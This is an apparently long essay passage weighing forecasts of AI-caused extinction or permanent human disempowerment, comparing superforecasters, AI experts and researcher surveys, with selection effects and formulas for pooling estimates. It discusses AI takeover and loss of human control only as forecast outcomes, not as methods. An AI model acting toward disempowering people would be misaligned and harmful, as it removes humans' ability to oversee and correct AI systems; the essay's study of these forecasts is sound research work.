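The two groups agreed most about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of three outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10. Karger thinks the groups disagree mostly about timing, with the concerned group expecting trouble before 2100 and the sceptics spreading the risk over the millennium.

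The two groups agree less than their thousand-year forecasts suggest, because that question covered different outcomes as well as a longer period. If the sceptics' 30% reflected a constant yearly risk, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than twenty times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe by then. So either they thought the danger would grow over the centuries, or most of their 30% was for outcomes in which humanity survives. The difficulty of killing everyone explains at most part of the disagreement about risk before 2100, because the groups also disagreed about the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die by then. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

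Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%), but they disagreed about how much power it would have. The concerned group's median estimate for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also gave only a 2% chance to a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070, while the concerned group gave it 43%. The sceptics evidently expected powerful AI to change the world much less, because they thought physical work and a long list of awkward tasks would keep people necessary.

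This suggests that the XPT's sixfold gap after AGI is still partly a disagreement about capability. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the XPT who was more worried about AI than most, guessed that about half of the dispute there was over how powerful AI will become this century. Assuming that AGI exists doesn't settle whether it will be a capable office worker or something far beyond any human. But capability doesn't explain the whole disagreement. When the institute asked participants to assume growth above 15% in some year before 2070, the concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe at 26% and the sceptics put it at 0.5%.

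The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither comparison is obviously right. No past technology has pursued goals of its own, but the mammals could not design humans or test them first, as people can with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, and some early reviewers suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The institute has proposed studying whether such traits influence the forecasts.

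### The METR pilot

In 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, METR and the institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about a possible runaway in AI research. They asked how likely it was that progress would triple in speed, so that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a proportional gain in computing power and algorithms combined as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts gave this a 20% chance and the superforecasters 8%.

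When the participants then assumed that AI systems could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, and the superforecasters' rose to 18%. A clear demonstration of such ability would therefore remove most of the two groups' disagreement about progress.

Agreement about acceleration would not remove the two groups' disagreement about its effects. The survey covered four extreme events, including the world's energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions but left them far apart. In their written reasons, experts generally took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided on that, and expected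 physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme effects.

This repeats the XPT's pattern three years later, with a new sample and concrete measures. METR treats the results as only suggestive, since some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts were also unusual in that all had some experience forecasting AI trends and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

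### Did superforecasters know enough about AI?

The charge that superforecasters didn't understand the subject comes partly from people who worked with them. McCluskey, whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, found that many suspected recent AI progress was hype of the kind that had disappointed people before. He could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. One believed that nobody knew how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, he accepted that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey thought the man probably had similar objections that never came up. The persuasion effort was spread over 59 questions, which left little time to find them.

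A former employee of Metaculus gave a harsher account in an online discussion. He had often asked professional forecasters about the risk from AI as part of his job, and he frequently found almost no awareness of the arguments and no interest in them. When someone suggested that the forecasters might just disagree, he answered that disagreeing would mean understanding the arguments and having a reply to them, which he hadn't seen.

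These reports deserve some weight because both men knew the forecasters personally, and McCluskey is a superforecaster himself. But both were already worried about AI, and people tend to find their opponents poorly informed. McCluskey's account also counts against the experts. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, who was less worried about AI, complained that most of the worried camp had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

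Defenders of the superforecasters reply that extinction by AI is partly a geopolitical question. It would probably involve a struggle over weapons, supply chains and governments, and people who build language models have no special knowledge of such struggles. Good Judgment's review of the Carlsmith report partly supports this. Its superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether a damaging failure would grow until humanity lost power. Their optimism was therefore about how people and institutions would respond, where knowledge of machine learning helps least. But their record comes from forecasting dealings between human governments over months, so it is a poor guide to a conflict with an opponent that thinks faster than any government.

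Defenders also point out that the superforecasters had access to the earlier expert estimates and chose lower ones. They therefore knew what many specialists believed, but they may not have understood the reasoning, which they would not have learned from a list of seven numbers.

The 2023 collaboration is the best evidence that informed people can remain sceptical. After a median of 80 hours, its sceptics could state the case for concern well enough to satisfy the researchers, yet their median estimate was lower than the XPT superforecasters'. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain the views of those eleven. But they were sceptics picked partly for the quality of their reasoning, so their views don't show where a typical superforecaster would end up after the same 80 hours.

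## Who was selected into each group

The institute picked the eleven sceptics in its 2023 project for their scepticism. It recruited the XPT's two groups on other grounds, but people sort themselves by opinion before they are recruited. Those who find the case for AI danger convincing are more likely to work on it professionally and to answer surveys about it. If enough people sort themselves this way, two groups with the same evidence and equal skill will still give different answers.

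### Meetups, careers and money

The institute's full report on the XPT includes one direct measure of sorting, which is attendance at effective altruism meetups. Of the experts, 42% (about 34 people) had attended one, compared with 9% of the superforecasters (about 8 people). The experts included specialists in nuclear weapons, disease and climate as well as AI, so the share among AI experts may have been higher. Attendance is a crude measure, since some people go once out of curiosity and others go because they already worry about AI.

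Samotsvety's odds on an AI takeover roughly halve if one leaves out the members with deep ties to effective altruism, which gives a rough idea of how much selection could matter. Halving the odds on the XPT experts' 3% gives 1.5%, still four times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The five remaining members are too few to support a reliable correction, and the method treats involvement in effective altruism purely as a source of error, although some members may have joined because they had understood a good argument.

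Career choice probably adds to the selection effect, because few people spend their working lives on a danger they put at one in ten thousand. In an online discussion of the XPT results, one reader went further and argued that AI safety researchers need the risk to be high to protect their jobs and standing. Another was baffled and said that hardly anyone who wanted to be rich or famous would choose AI safety.

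The argument that specialists have an incentive to overstate the risk is easy to reverse, since AI developers stand to make far more money if the public thinks the risk is low. The same argument would also apply to specialists in climate change or nuclear war, however serious those dangers are. On nuclear proliferation, where Tetlock's team could check forecasts after 25 years, the specialists raised fewer false alarms than the non-specialists.

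Developers also control much of the evidence. In November 2026 METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic had redacted the most important data, saying competitors could use them. An outsider can't tell whether those data would have strengthened or weakened the case for alarm.

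Some of the highest estimates come from people who work or have worked at AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for the first two, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and called that absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some people inside the companies hold such views, but not how common those views are.

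### Were the superforecasters really superforecasters?

Complaints about the other group come mostly from participants who wrote online after the results appeared. One believed that the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster, though he said he wasn't one. He recalled that only about a third of his team joined the discussion, and that one member said humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another participant had the impression that superforecasters were not selected very strictly. A third, who was neither an academic nor a superforecaster, signed up after reading about the tournament on a blog. He stopped taking part early on and did not know whether the institute had used his answers.

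These reports come from a handful of people, and disappointed participants are probably more likely to post than satisfied ones. Even if the reports are accurate, they do little to explain why the superforecasters' estimates were so low. When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median for AI extinction was 2%, about five times the superforecasters' figure, so ordinary people in the group would probably have raised its median. Careless zeros would have lowered it, but only seven participants answered zero. Even if all seven were superforecasters, removing them would move the median up by only three or four places in a ranking of 88. The superforecasters also scored far better than the public on the questions that have resolved, so the organisers probably didn't let in many people without skill.

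Low effort matters more for how many separate judgments the median contains. One biology expert wrote that on the AI questions he had simply gone along with what everyone else was predicting, because he had little to contribute. Some superforecasters may have done the same, and even those who worked alone share habits of thought. If r is the correlation between any two members' errors, an average of n people is as accurate as an average of

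$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With r = 0.3, the 88 superforecasters are worth about 3.2 independent forecasters and the 29 AI experts about 3.1. Nobody knows the real value of r for extinction. The superforecasters' success at predicting one another's answers suggests that theirs is well above zero, and Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world in which two of the most alarmed and influential voices are married to each other. With correlations of this size, the superforecasters' larger numbers give them almost no advantage.

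### Forecasters who leave

A superforecaster who becomes seriously worried about AI may stop forecasting and go to work on AI safety. Suppose 100 equally able people study the question, and 55 conclude that the risk is 0.4% while 45 conclude that it is 3%. If 20 of the worried ones then leave to become specialists, the median is 0.4% among the remaining forecasters and 3% among the specialists. Both medians would be the same if 45 people had concluded 0.4% and 55 had concluded 3% before 20 of the worried ones left. But the median of the original 100 would then be 3% instead of 0.4%, and someone who sees only the two groups' medians can't tell which case is the real one.

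It is unlikely that a fifth of all superforecasters left for this reason. If ten worried people had left who would otherwise have taken part in the XPT, including them would move the superforecasters' median up by five places in the ranking of answers. When ten people skipped the closing survey, the median moved down by at most five places, which lowered it from 0.38% to 0.225%. If the answers are spread about as thinly above the median as below it, including the missing ten would raise it from 0.38% to 0.6% or 0.7%.

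### Extreme about 2100, ordinary about 2024

In their journal article on the XPT, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They attribute this, like those participants' overestimates of other people's forecasts, to people seeking confirmation of their views more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong, as with forecasts about 2100 rather than 2024. By contrast, perfectly rational participants' forecasts should have moved closer together during the tournament.

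The finding also has explanations that don't involve bias. Disagreements about growth compound over time. If one forecaster expects AI's task lengths to double every four months and another expects every seven, their forecasts differ by a factor of only 2.4 after one year, but by about 86 after five. The first forecaster will look ordinary on short-range questions and extreme on long-range ones. So will someone who thinks the danger begins only with AGI and expects AGI around 2045, because she has no reason to forecast anything unusual for 2024.

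How extreme an estimate looks also depends on the scale. In percentage points, 29% is much further from 0.4% than 0.004% is, but in log odds the two are equally far from it. Someone who gives a very low figure for 2100 is as safe from embarrassment as someone who gives a high one, so the confirmation theory should apply to confident sceptics too.

Worried participants overestimated other people's answers, perhaps partly because many of the people they know are also worried. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. That is a poor guide to the estimates that a tournament with a mixed group of participants will produce.

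Since then, some of the most worried people have also made extreme claims about the near future. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. This is some evidence against the idea that worried people save their boldest claims for dates when nobody can check them. But nobody will be able to score "reasonable chance" because it isn't a number, and Mother Jones adds that most of the community expects such risks in a few years rather than a few months.

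### Asking thousands of AI researchers

Readers who distrust the specialists can look at what ordinary AI researchers think. AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety community, has surveyed them four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round. It invited people who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Their median probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%, though one of the three versions of the question produced a median of 10%.

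AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

These figures can't be compared directly with the XPT's 3%, because the question includes permanent disempowerment and its main version sets no date. If extinction accounts for a quarter to a half of the probability respondents gave, the 2023 median implies roughly a 1% to 2.5% chance of extinction alone, and the 2024 median 2.5% to 5%. The XPT experts' 3% is therefore about the same as the estimate from a much broader sample of people who build AI.

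AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey addresses the concern that worried researchers are more likely to reply. It notes that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave the same 5% median estimate of the risk as everyone else. Women were about a third less likely than average to reply and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, but their estimates of the risk were higher.

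None of this is direct evidence about the 90% who didn't answer the latest round, but we can roughly limit how much they could change the result. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. If the non-respondents resemble the less worried half of those who replied, the median for all the researchers invited would be just above 1%. It could be lower only if the non-respondents were even less worried than that half, which is possible but would be surprising given the answers of people who had barely thought about the subject.

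The respondents' other answers don't look like those of campaigners either. Portfolio reports that 34% wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years and 34% wanted it slower. While 83% thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. They also make their living from AI, so any financial bias should lower their estimates. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on.

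Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the question's framing and links the survey to effective altruism's preoccupation with AI. Portfolio mentions a survey that put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about deepfakes. AI Impacts also points out that the larger survey had a response rate of only 4%.

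The answers are inconsistent, which is a better reason for caution. In the December 2024 round, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so Grace and colleagues could not explain the similar gap they found in earlier rounds. If nearly identical questions produce dates 56 years apart, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction can't mean much.

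### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Ordinary researchers are more independent of the AI safety community than the XPT's experts, but many of them don't know the community's arguments. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 21% of the AI experts Severin Field surveyed in 2025 had heard of instrumental convergence, the worried members' strongest argument in the XPT. The respondents least familiar with safety theory were also the least worried.

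Perhaps the arguments are good and convince those who study them, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. Two other results suggest that familiarity doesn't fully explain how worried people are. AI Impacts found the same median among people who had hardly thought about the subject, and the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration remained sceptical after studying it at length.

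Self-selection can strongly affect a group's estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event on the subject at Harvard, attendees' median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was in the 40–60% range.

| Who answered | How they came to be in the sample | Median |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Accuracy in past tournaments | 0.38% (extinction only) |
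| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Knowledge of AI risk | 3% (extinction only) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Recent publications; 15% replied | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Recent publications; 10% replied | 10% |
| Existential-risk and AI safety leaders, 2026 | Attendance at a summit in their field | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Chose to attend an event on AI risk | 40–60% |

The last four groups answered similar questions, and among them, estimates were higher when getting into the sample required more interest in AI risk. The later surveys also followed several more years of rapid progress in AI, so the trend can't be attributed to selection alone.

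### The record of the highest estimates

If superforecasters' past accuracy matters, so does that of the people with the highest estimates. One of the best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. Ben Garfinkel, posting as bmg (2022), examined his record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* and gives two fairly clear examples of bad predictions. Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to cause human extinction in the near term, and he thought his own team had a substantial chance of building AGI before 2010. Garfinkel considers another example more disputable, Yudkowsky's great confidence that AI would advance in a sudden, localised jump and without much computing power.

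Garfinkel himself calls his examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes cherry-picked, so they can't measure his overall accuracy. A list of the superforecasters' worst forecasts would also look bad, and might begin with the 2.3% chance they gave AI of reaching gold-medal level at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both lists are still useful because the known errors lean the same way as each side's estimate of AI risk, which nobody can check yet. Yudkowsky expected dramatic events that didn't happen, and his estimate of the risk is very high. The superforecasters, whose estimate is very low, underestimated how fast AI would progress.

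Garfinkel's examples are a reason to discount Yudkowsky's own estimate, and perhaps the estimates of people who rely heavily on his judgment. They are a much weaker reason to discount the 3% from the XPT's experts or the 5% and 10% from thousands of AI researchers, most of whom had probably never thought about the subject in his terms.

### What an outsider can correct for

Together, the two rough corrections above would shrink the gap between the groups from about eightfold to two and a half times. Halving the experts' odds to account for their ties to effective altruism lowers their estimate to 1.5%, and adding ten missing worried forecasters raises the superforecasters' estimate to about 0.6%. Both corrections are probably too large. The surveys of AI researchers suggest that the experts' figure shouldn't fall by half, and there is no direct evidence that even ten superforecasters left.

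Nobody knows how much of each group's opinion its members held before they learned about AI and how much they formed afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to pay people with no view on AI risk to study the best arguments on both sides for some weeks, then record their views. The 2023 collaboration gave its participants nearly that much study time, but they had already taken sides.

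## Setting the weights and using the result

An outsider who can't wait for such a study has to decide now how much weight to give each group's answer. An exchange in an online discussion covered both sides of that decision. A researcher who works on AI risk argued that superforecasters' views on the subject should hardly change anyone else's. He accepted four reasons for deferring to someone: they have a good record in exactly the field in question; they belong to a profession that selects hard for correct beliefs, such as mathematics; their arguments tend to prove right; or they are honest and far more intelligent than you.

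In his view, superforecasters met none of these conditions on AI. They had badly underestimated progress on benchmarks, and becoming a superforecaster is much easier than becoming a mathematician. The main argument he had heard from them was that new technologies rarely cause extinction, and he thought this overlooked how unusual a machine smarter than people would be. He saw no more reason to defer to them for their general intelligence than to defer to someone with a perfect SAT score. A forecaster in the same discussion guessed, very roughly, that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff would qualify as superforecasters if they put in the time.

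The reply's writer started from the superforecasters' view and asked how far the evidence should move an outsider away from it. The writer argued that AI risk depends on regulation, technical progress and how fast businesses adopt new tools, and that nobody has a proven record on all of these, so a "domain expert" may be little more than a person with strong opinions about a complicated subject. The writer agreed that the benchmark results should shift some weight towards people who had predicted AI better, but wanted somebody to work through the mathematics.

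Requiring a track record in the exact field is too strict to help, because nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. Judging forecasters by their arguments works only for people who can assess those arguments, and they have less need to defer. Most outsiders have only the measured track records and some knowledge of how each group was formed. They can use these to set rough weights, and the request in the reply for the mathematics is fair.

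Ezra Karger would rather not set weights. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, he said that superforecasters may deserve more trust if the coming decades resemble the ordinary times in which they earned their record, and specialists may deserve more if AI is changing too fast for anyone else to follow. But he objected to weights that "put our answer somewhere in the middle", because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. Three superforecasters had turned down his invitation to take part because they thought the experts were mistaken about these risks, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most worried experts may also have stayed away, to spend the time reducing the danger instead.

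### Two ways to pool the estimates

Let p_E be the experts' 3%, p_S the superforecasters' 0.38%, and w the weight on the experts, between 0 and 1. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

$$P = w\,p_E + (1-w)\,p_S$$

The main alternative averages the log odds:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = w\ln\frac{p_E}{1-p_E} + (1-w)\ln\frac{p_S}{1-p_S}$$

With equal weights, the weighted average is 1.69%. The log-odds version uses the odds against extinction, which are about 32 to 1 on the experts' figure and 262 to 1 on the superforecasters'. The square root of 32 × 262 is about 92, and odds of 92 to 1 against are a probability of about 1.07%.

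The weighted average suits someone who thinks that one of the groups is right but doesn't know which, and w is her probability that it is the experts. Averaging log odds suits someone who thinks both groups interpreted the same evidence with some error, and that each was as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

The formulas also react differently to extreme answers. If the superforecasters had said one in a million instead of 0.38%, the weighted average would fall only from 1.69% to 1.5%, because the experts' half contributes 1.5 points. The log-odds result would fall from 1.07% to about 0.02%. A single answer of exactly zero, which some XPT participants gave, makes the log-odds result zero whatever the other answers are.

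Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a prize competition on AI forecasts, argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His own best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6%, but he preferred to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That statement is useful for describing what is likely, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The risk is probably tiny, yet an insurer covering many such cases would pay out on 2.1% of them. Pooling the log odds gives 0.17%, and premiums based on that figure would fall far short of the claims.

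When a decision depends on expected losses, the weighted average is usually the better choice, provided the weights are the probabilities that each group is right. The 2023 collaboration supports treating the disagreement this way, because its two sides understood each other and still didn't converge. That would be surprising if they had only misread the same evidence by different amounts.

Neither formula can give an answer below 0.38% or above 3%, so neither deals with Karger's worry. To allow for it, an outsider could put 10% on a risk a tenth of the superforecasters' figure (0.038%), 10% on a risk ten times the experts' (30%), and split the remaining 80% equally between the two groups' figures. The log-odds result barely changes, to 1.1%. The weighted average rises to 4.4%, about two thirds of which comes from the 30% possibility. So anyone who uses the weighted average and thinks both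 groups might be far off will end up above both, unless she thinks they are much more likely to be too high than too low.

### Weights from the record

The four AI results from the XPT are the clearest evidence for giving the experts more weight. If the results were independent, they favour the experts by a Bayes factor (the ratio of the two groups' probabilities for what happened) of about 65. If they count as one surprise, the Bayes factor is the typical ratio for a single result, about 2.8.

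That factor concerns predictions of benchmark scores, and the outsider wants to know about extinction. She can allow for the difference by raising the factor K to a power a between 0 and 1. At a = 1, skill at predicting benchmarks carries over to extinction completely, and at a = 0 it is irrelevant. If w₀ is the experts' starting weight, their new weight follows from

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{w_0}{1-w_0}\times K^{a}$$

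If we start with equal weights and set K = 2.8 and a = 1, the experts' weight rises from 50% to 74%, and the weighted average rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. The table gives results for other choices, with the weighted average first in each cell and the log-odds figure second.

| How the AI results count | Factor | Experts start at 20% | Experts start at 50% | Experts start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
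| Not at all (a = 0) | 1 | 0.9% / 0.6% | 1.7% / 1.1% | 2.5% / 2.0% |
| One surprise, a = 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.0% / 0.6% | 1.9% / 1.2% | 2.6% / 2.2% |
| One surprise, a = 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.2% / 0.7% | 2.0% / 1.4% | 2.7% / 2.3% |
| One surprise, a = 1 | 2.8 | 1.5% / 0.9% | 2.3% / 1.8% | 2.8% / 2.5% |
| Four independent results, a = 1 | 65 | 2.8% / 2.7% | 3.0% / 2.9% | 3.0% / 3.0% |

The starting weight affects the weighted average more than the AI results do, unless all four results are treated as independent. Raising the experts' starting weight from 20% to 80% nearly triples the average in the top row. The AI results, counted as one surprise, raise the average by at most about 60% in any column.

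Equal starting weights seem reasonable because the two groups tied on the XPT's 38 resolved questions. Someone who accepts the reply's position that superforecasters are the natural starting point could give the experts 20% instead. But that weighting would need evidence that superforecasters generally forecast better than specialists, and the studies that compare them directly provide little.

The XPT's closing survey gives a rough way to choose the power. The ninefold gap between the groups came from a 1.5-fold difference over whether AGI would arrive by 2070 and a sixfold difference over how dangerous it would be. On a logarithmic scale, timing accounts for a little under a fifth of the gap. If benchmark scores bear only on timing, a power of about 0.2 is fair. If they also bear on how capable AI will become, and McCluskey was right to guess that this was about half of the dispute, the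 power should be nearer 0.5. Starting from equal weights, this range gives a combined estimate of 1.8% to 2.0% by the weighted average and 1.2% to 1.4% by log odds.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. This favours the lower end, because there is no direct evidence that people who predict benchmarks well are more likely to be right about extinction. A result from Steinhardt's forecasting contests favours a somewhat larger factor. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year, while Hypermind's forecasters kept underestimating progress, which suggests that knowledge of the field helps people correct this kind of error.

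An outsider could also update the groups' figures instead of the weights. The newer AGI dates imply roughly 0.4% to 0.8% for superforecasters and 2.4% to 4.8% for experts. With equal weights, averaging the midpoints, 0.6% and 3.6%, gives 2.1%, and pooling their log odds gives 1.5%. If she does this, she shouldn't also apply the full Bayes factor. Superforecasters moved their AGI dates partly because AI had beaten their expectations, so doing both would count the same surprises twice.

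Correcting for who joined each group lowers the pooled estimate. With the generous corrections in "Who was selected into each group", the figures become 0.6% and 1.5%, and both formulas give about 1%. The estimate therefore stays between about 1% and 2.5% under most reasonable choices, as long as the outsider accepts that one of the two medians is roughly right.

### Where the pooling goes wrong

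The calculations above use each group's median for convenience, but this is inconsistent. Anyone who takes a weighted average of the groups because either might be right should, for the same reason, average the individuals within each group. The median ignores how high the highest answers are. A reanalysis of the raw data found that, apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale between about one in a thousand and near certainty. A perfectly even spread over that range has a median of 3.2%, close to the real one, but a mean of about 14%. If the experts' actual mean was near that, their half of an equally weighted average would contribute about seven percentage points.

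A sign of this mistake is an argument that uses medians to calculate the pooled figure but justifies pooling by the need to take individual views seriously. Using medians is defensible, because a few careless answers can badly distort a mean, and the XPT certainly had careless answers. But choosing medians over means affects the result more than any of the weights in the table.

Estimates within each group also vary so widely that the median represents its members poorly. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, while the group medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, differ by a factor of eight. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecaster median,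 and a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. The groups overlap so much that knowing which one someone belonged to would not let you guess their answer with any precision.

Counting shared information twice is harder to notice. Karger recalled XPT discussions in which an expert based a forecast on Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Another participant remembered that about an eighth of his group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's forecast and put in their own numbers. An outsider who collects Ord's 10%, Carlsmith's 5%, the XPT experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, and gives each a quarter of the weight, gets 4.6%. She seems to have consulted four sources, but three of them share some of the same reasoning. (They also describe different outcomes over different periods.)

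The double counting can also favour the superforecasters. In the XPT's private first stage, the median estimates of AI extinction were 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts, and by the end they were 0.38% and 3%. If the superforecasters persuaded the experts to lower their estimates, the final 3% already includes some deference, and pooling it with 0.38% defers to the superforecasters again. Pooling the first-stage medians with equal weights gives 3.25% by the weighted average and 1.8% by log odds, much higher than pooling the final medians does. Karger warned against reading much into the change, since the news at the time may also have reassured the experts. Carlsmith avoided the problem because he noticed that his own 5% already allowed in part for people who disagreed with him.

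People also give individuals credit for a crowd's accuracy when they cite a group's record to support one person's estimate. On the XPT's resolved questions, taking the median improved accuracy by one standard deviation, equivalent to moving from the middle of the field to the top sixth. A single superforecaster's view on AI deserves much less weight than the median of 88, and so does the view of one AI researcher interviewed on television.

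### The case for using neither number

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who write about the limits of AI prediction, think governments should ignore all such figures. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgment backed by a good record.

The risk from asteroids can be estimated with good justification. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur, and data from nuclear tests help to show how much dust would darken the sky. AI extinction has no comparable past cases. The suggested comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. There is also no theory of how AI and governments will develop that forecasters could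 use as they use physics for asteroids.

That leaves judgment, and they argue that no track record can show whether a forecaster judges tiny risks well. If two forecasters knew the exact probability of every event, but one never gave an answer below 1%, she would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. To be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better, you would need roughly a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring, or a trillion under the Brier score.

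They think the errors probably push estimates upwards, partly because believers in AI's power choose to work on it and partly because a high estimate can signal loyalty to the AI safety community. Logarithmic scoring also heavily penalises carelessly dismissing a risk, so someone with a wide range in mind does best to report the higher part of it. They also expect later tournaments to cluster around the XPT's published medians, which would look like agreement but add no evidence.

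Their objection is also political. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation they could accept, and "this group of forecasters said 3%" isn't one. Restrictions on releasing AI models openly would heavily burden particular companies and users, who could reasonably ask what the number is based on.

This is a strong case against treating 0.38% or 3% as a measurement, but a weaker case for any particular policy. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also hold up if it were high. The undetectable errors can also be underestimates,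 since Brier scores are almost as poor at detecting a forecaster who puts every rare danger eight times too low as one who puts them too high.

An employee of Metaculus replied that everyone who discusses policy already makes forecasts, and that words such as "negligible" merely hide them. Different people also take the same phrase to mean very different probabilities. She thought the changes in a forecast over time were part of its value, citing Metaculus's question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community's estimate was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, when newspapers were still publishing confident predictions in both directions. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that a crowd can forecast a war without close precedents, but not that it can tell a 0.38% risk from a 3% one. The forecasters on Ukraine also had troop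 movements to watch.

Narayanan and Kapoor use some numbers themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit near 0.015%. They also say that anyone who gives the XPT figures any weight should use the superforecasters' figure, because past research found that domain experts do worse than trained forecasters. Direct comparisons support that claim only weakly, and on AI progress the XPT's experts did better than its superforecasters.

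Another reader raised a problem that affects both camps. A probability of extinction already includes the effect of whatever people will do to prevent it. Forecasters can easily estimate how likely an asteroid impact is if nobody intervenes, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies have to make their systems controllable to sell them. A government therefore can't learn from a pooled estimate of 2% how much any particular measure would reduce the risk, which is often more important for a decision.

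### Which decisions the gap changes

Karger suggests testing a decision with each group's figure to see whether the answer changes. If a policy is worthwhile at both 0.3% and 3%, we can choose it without settling which group is right.

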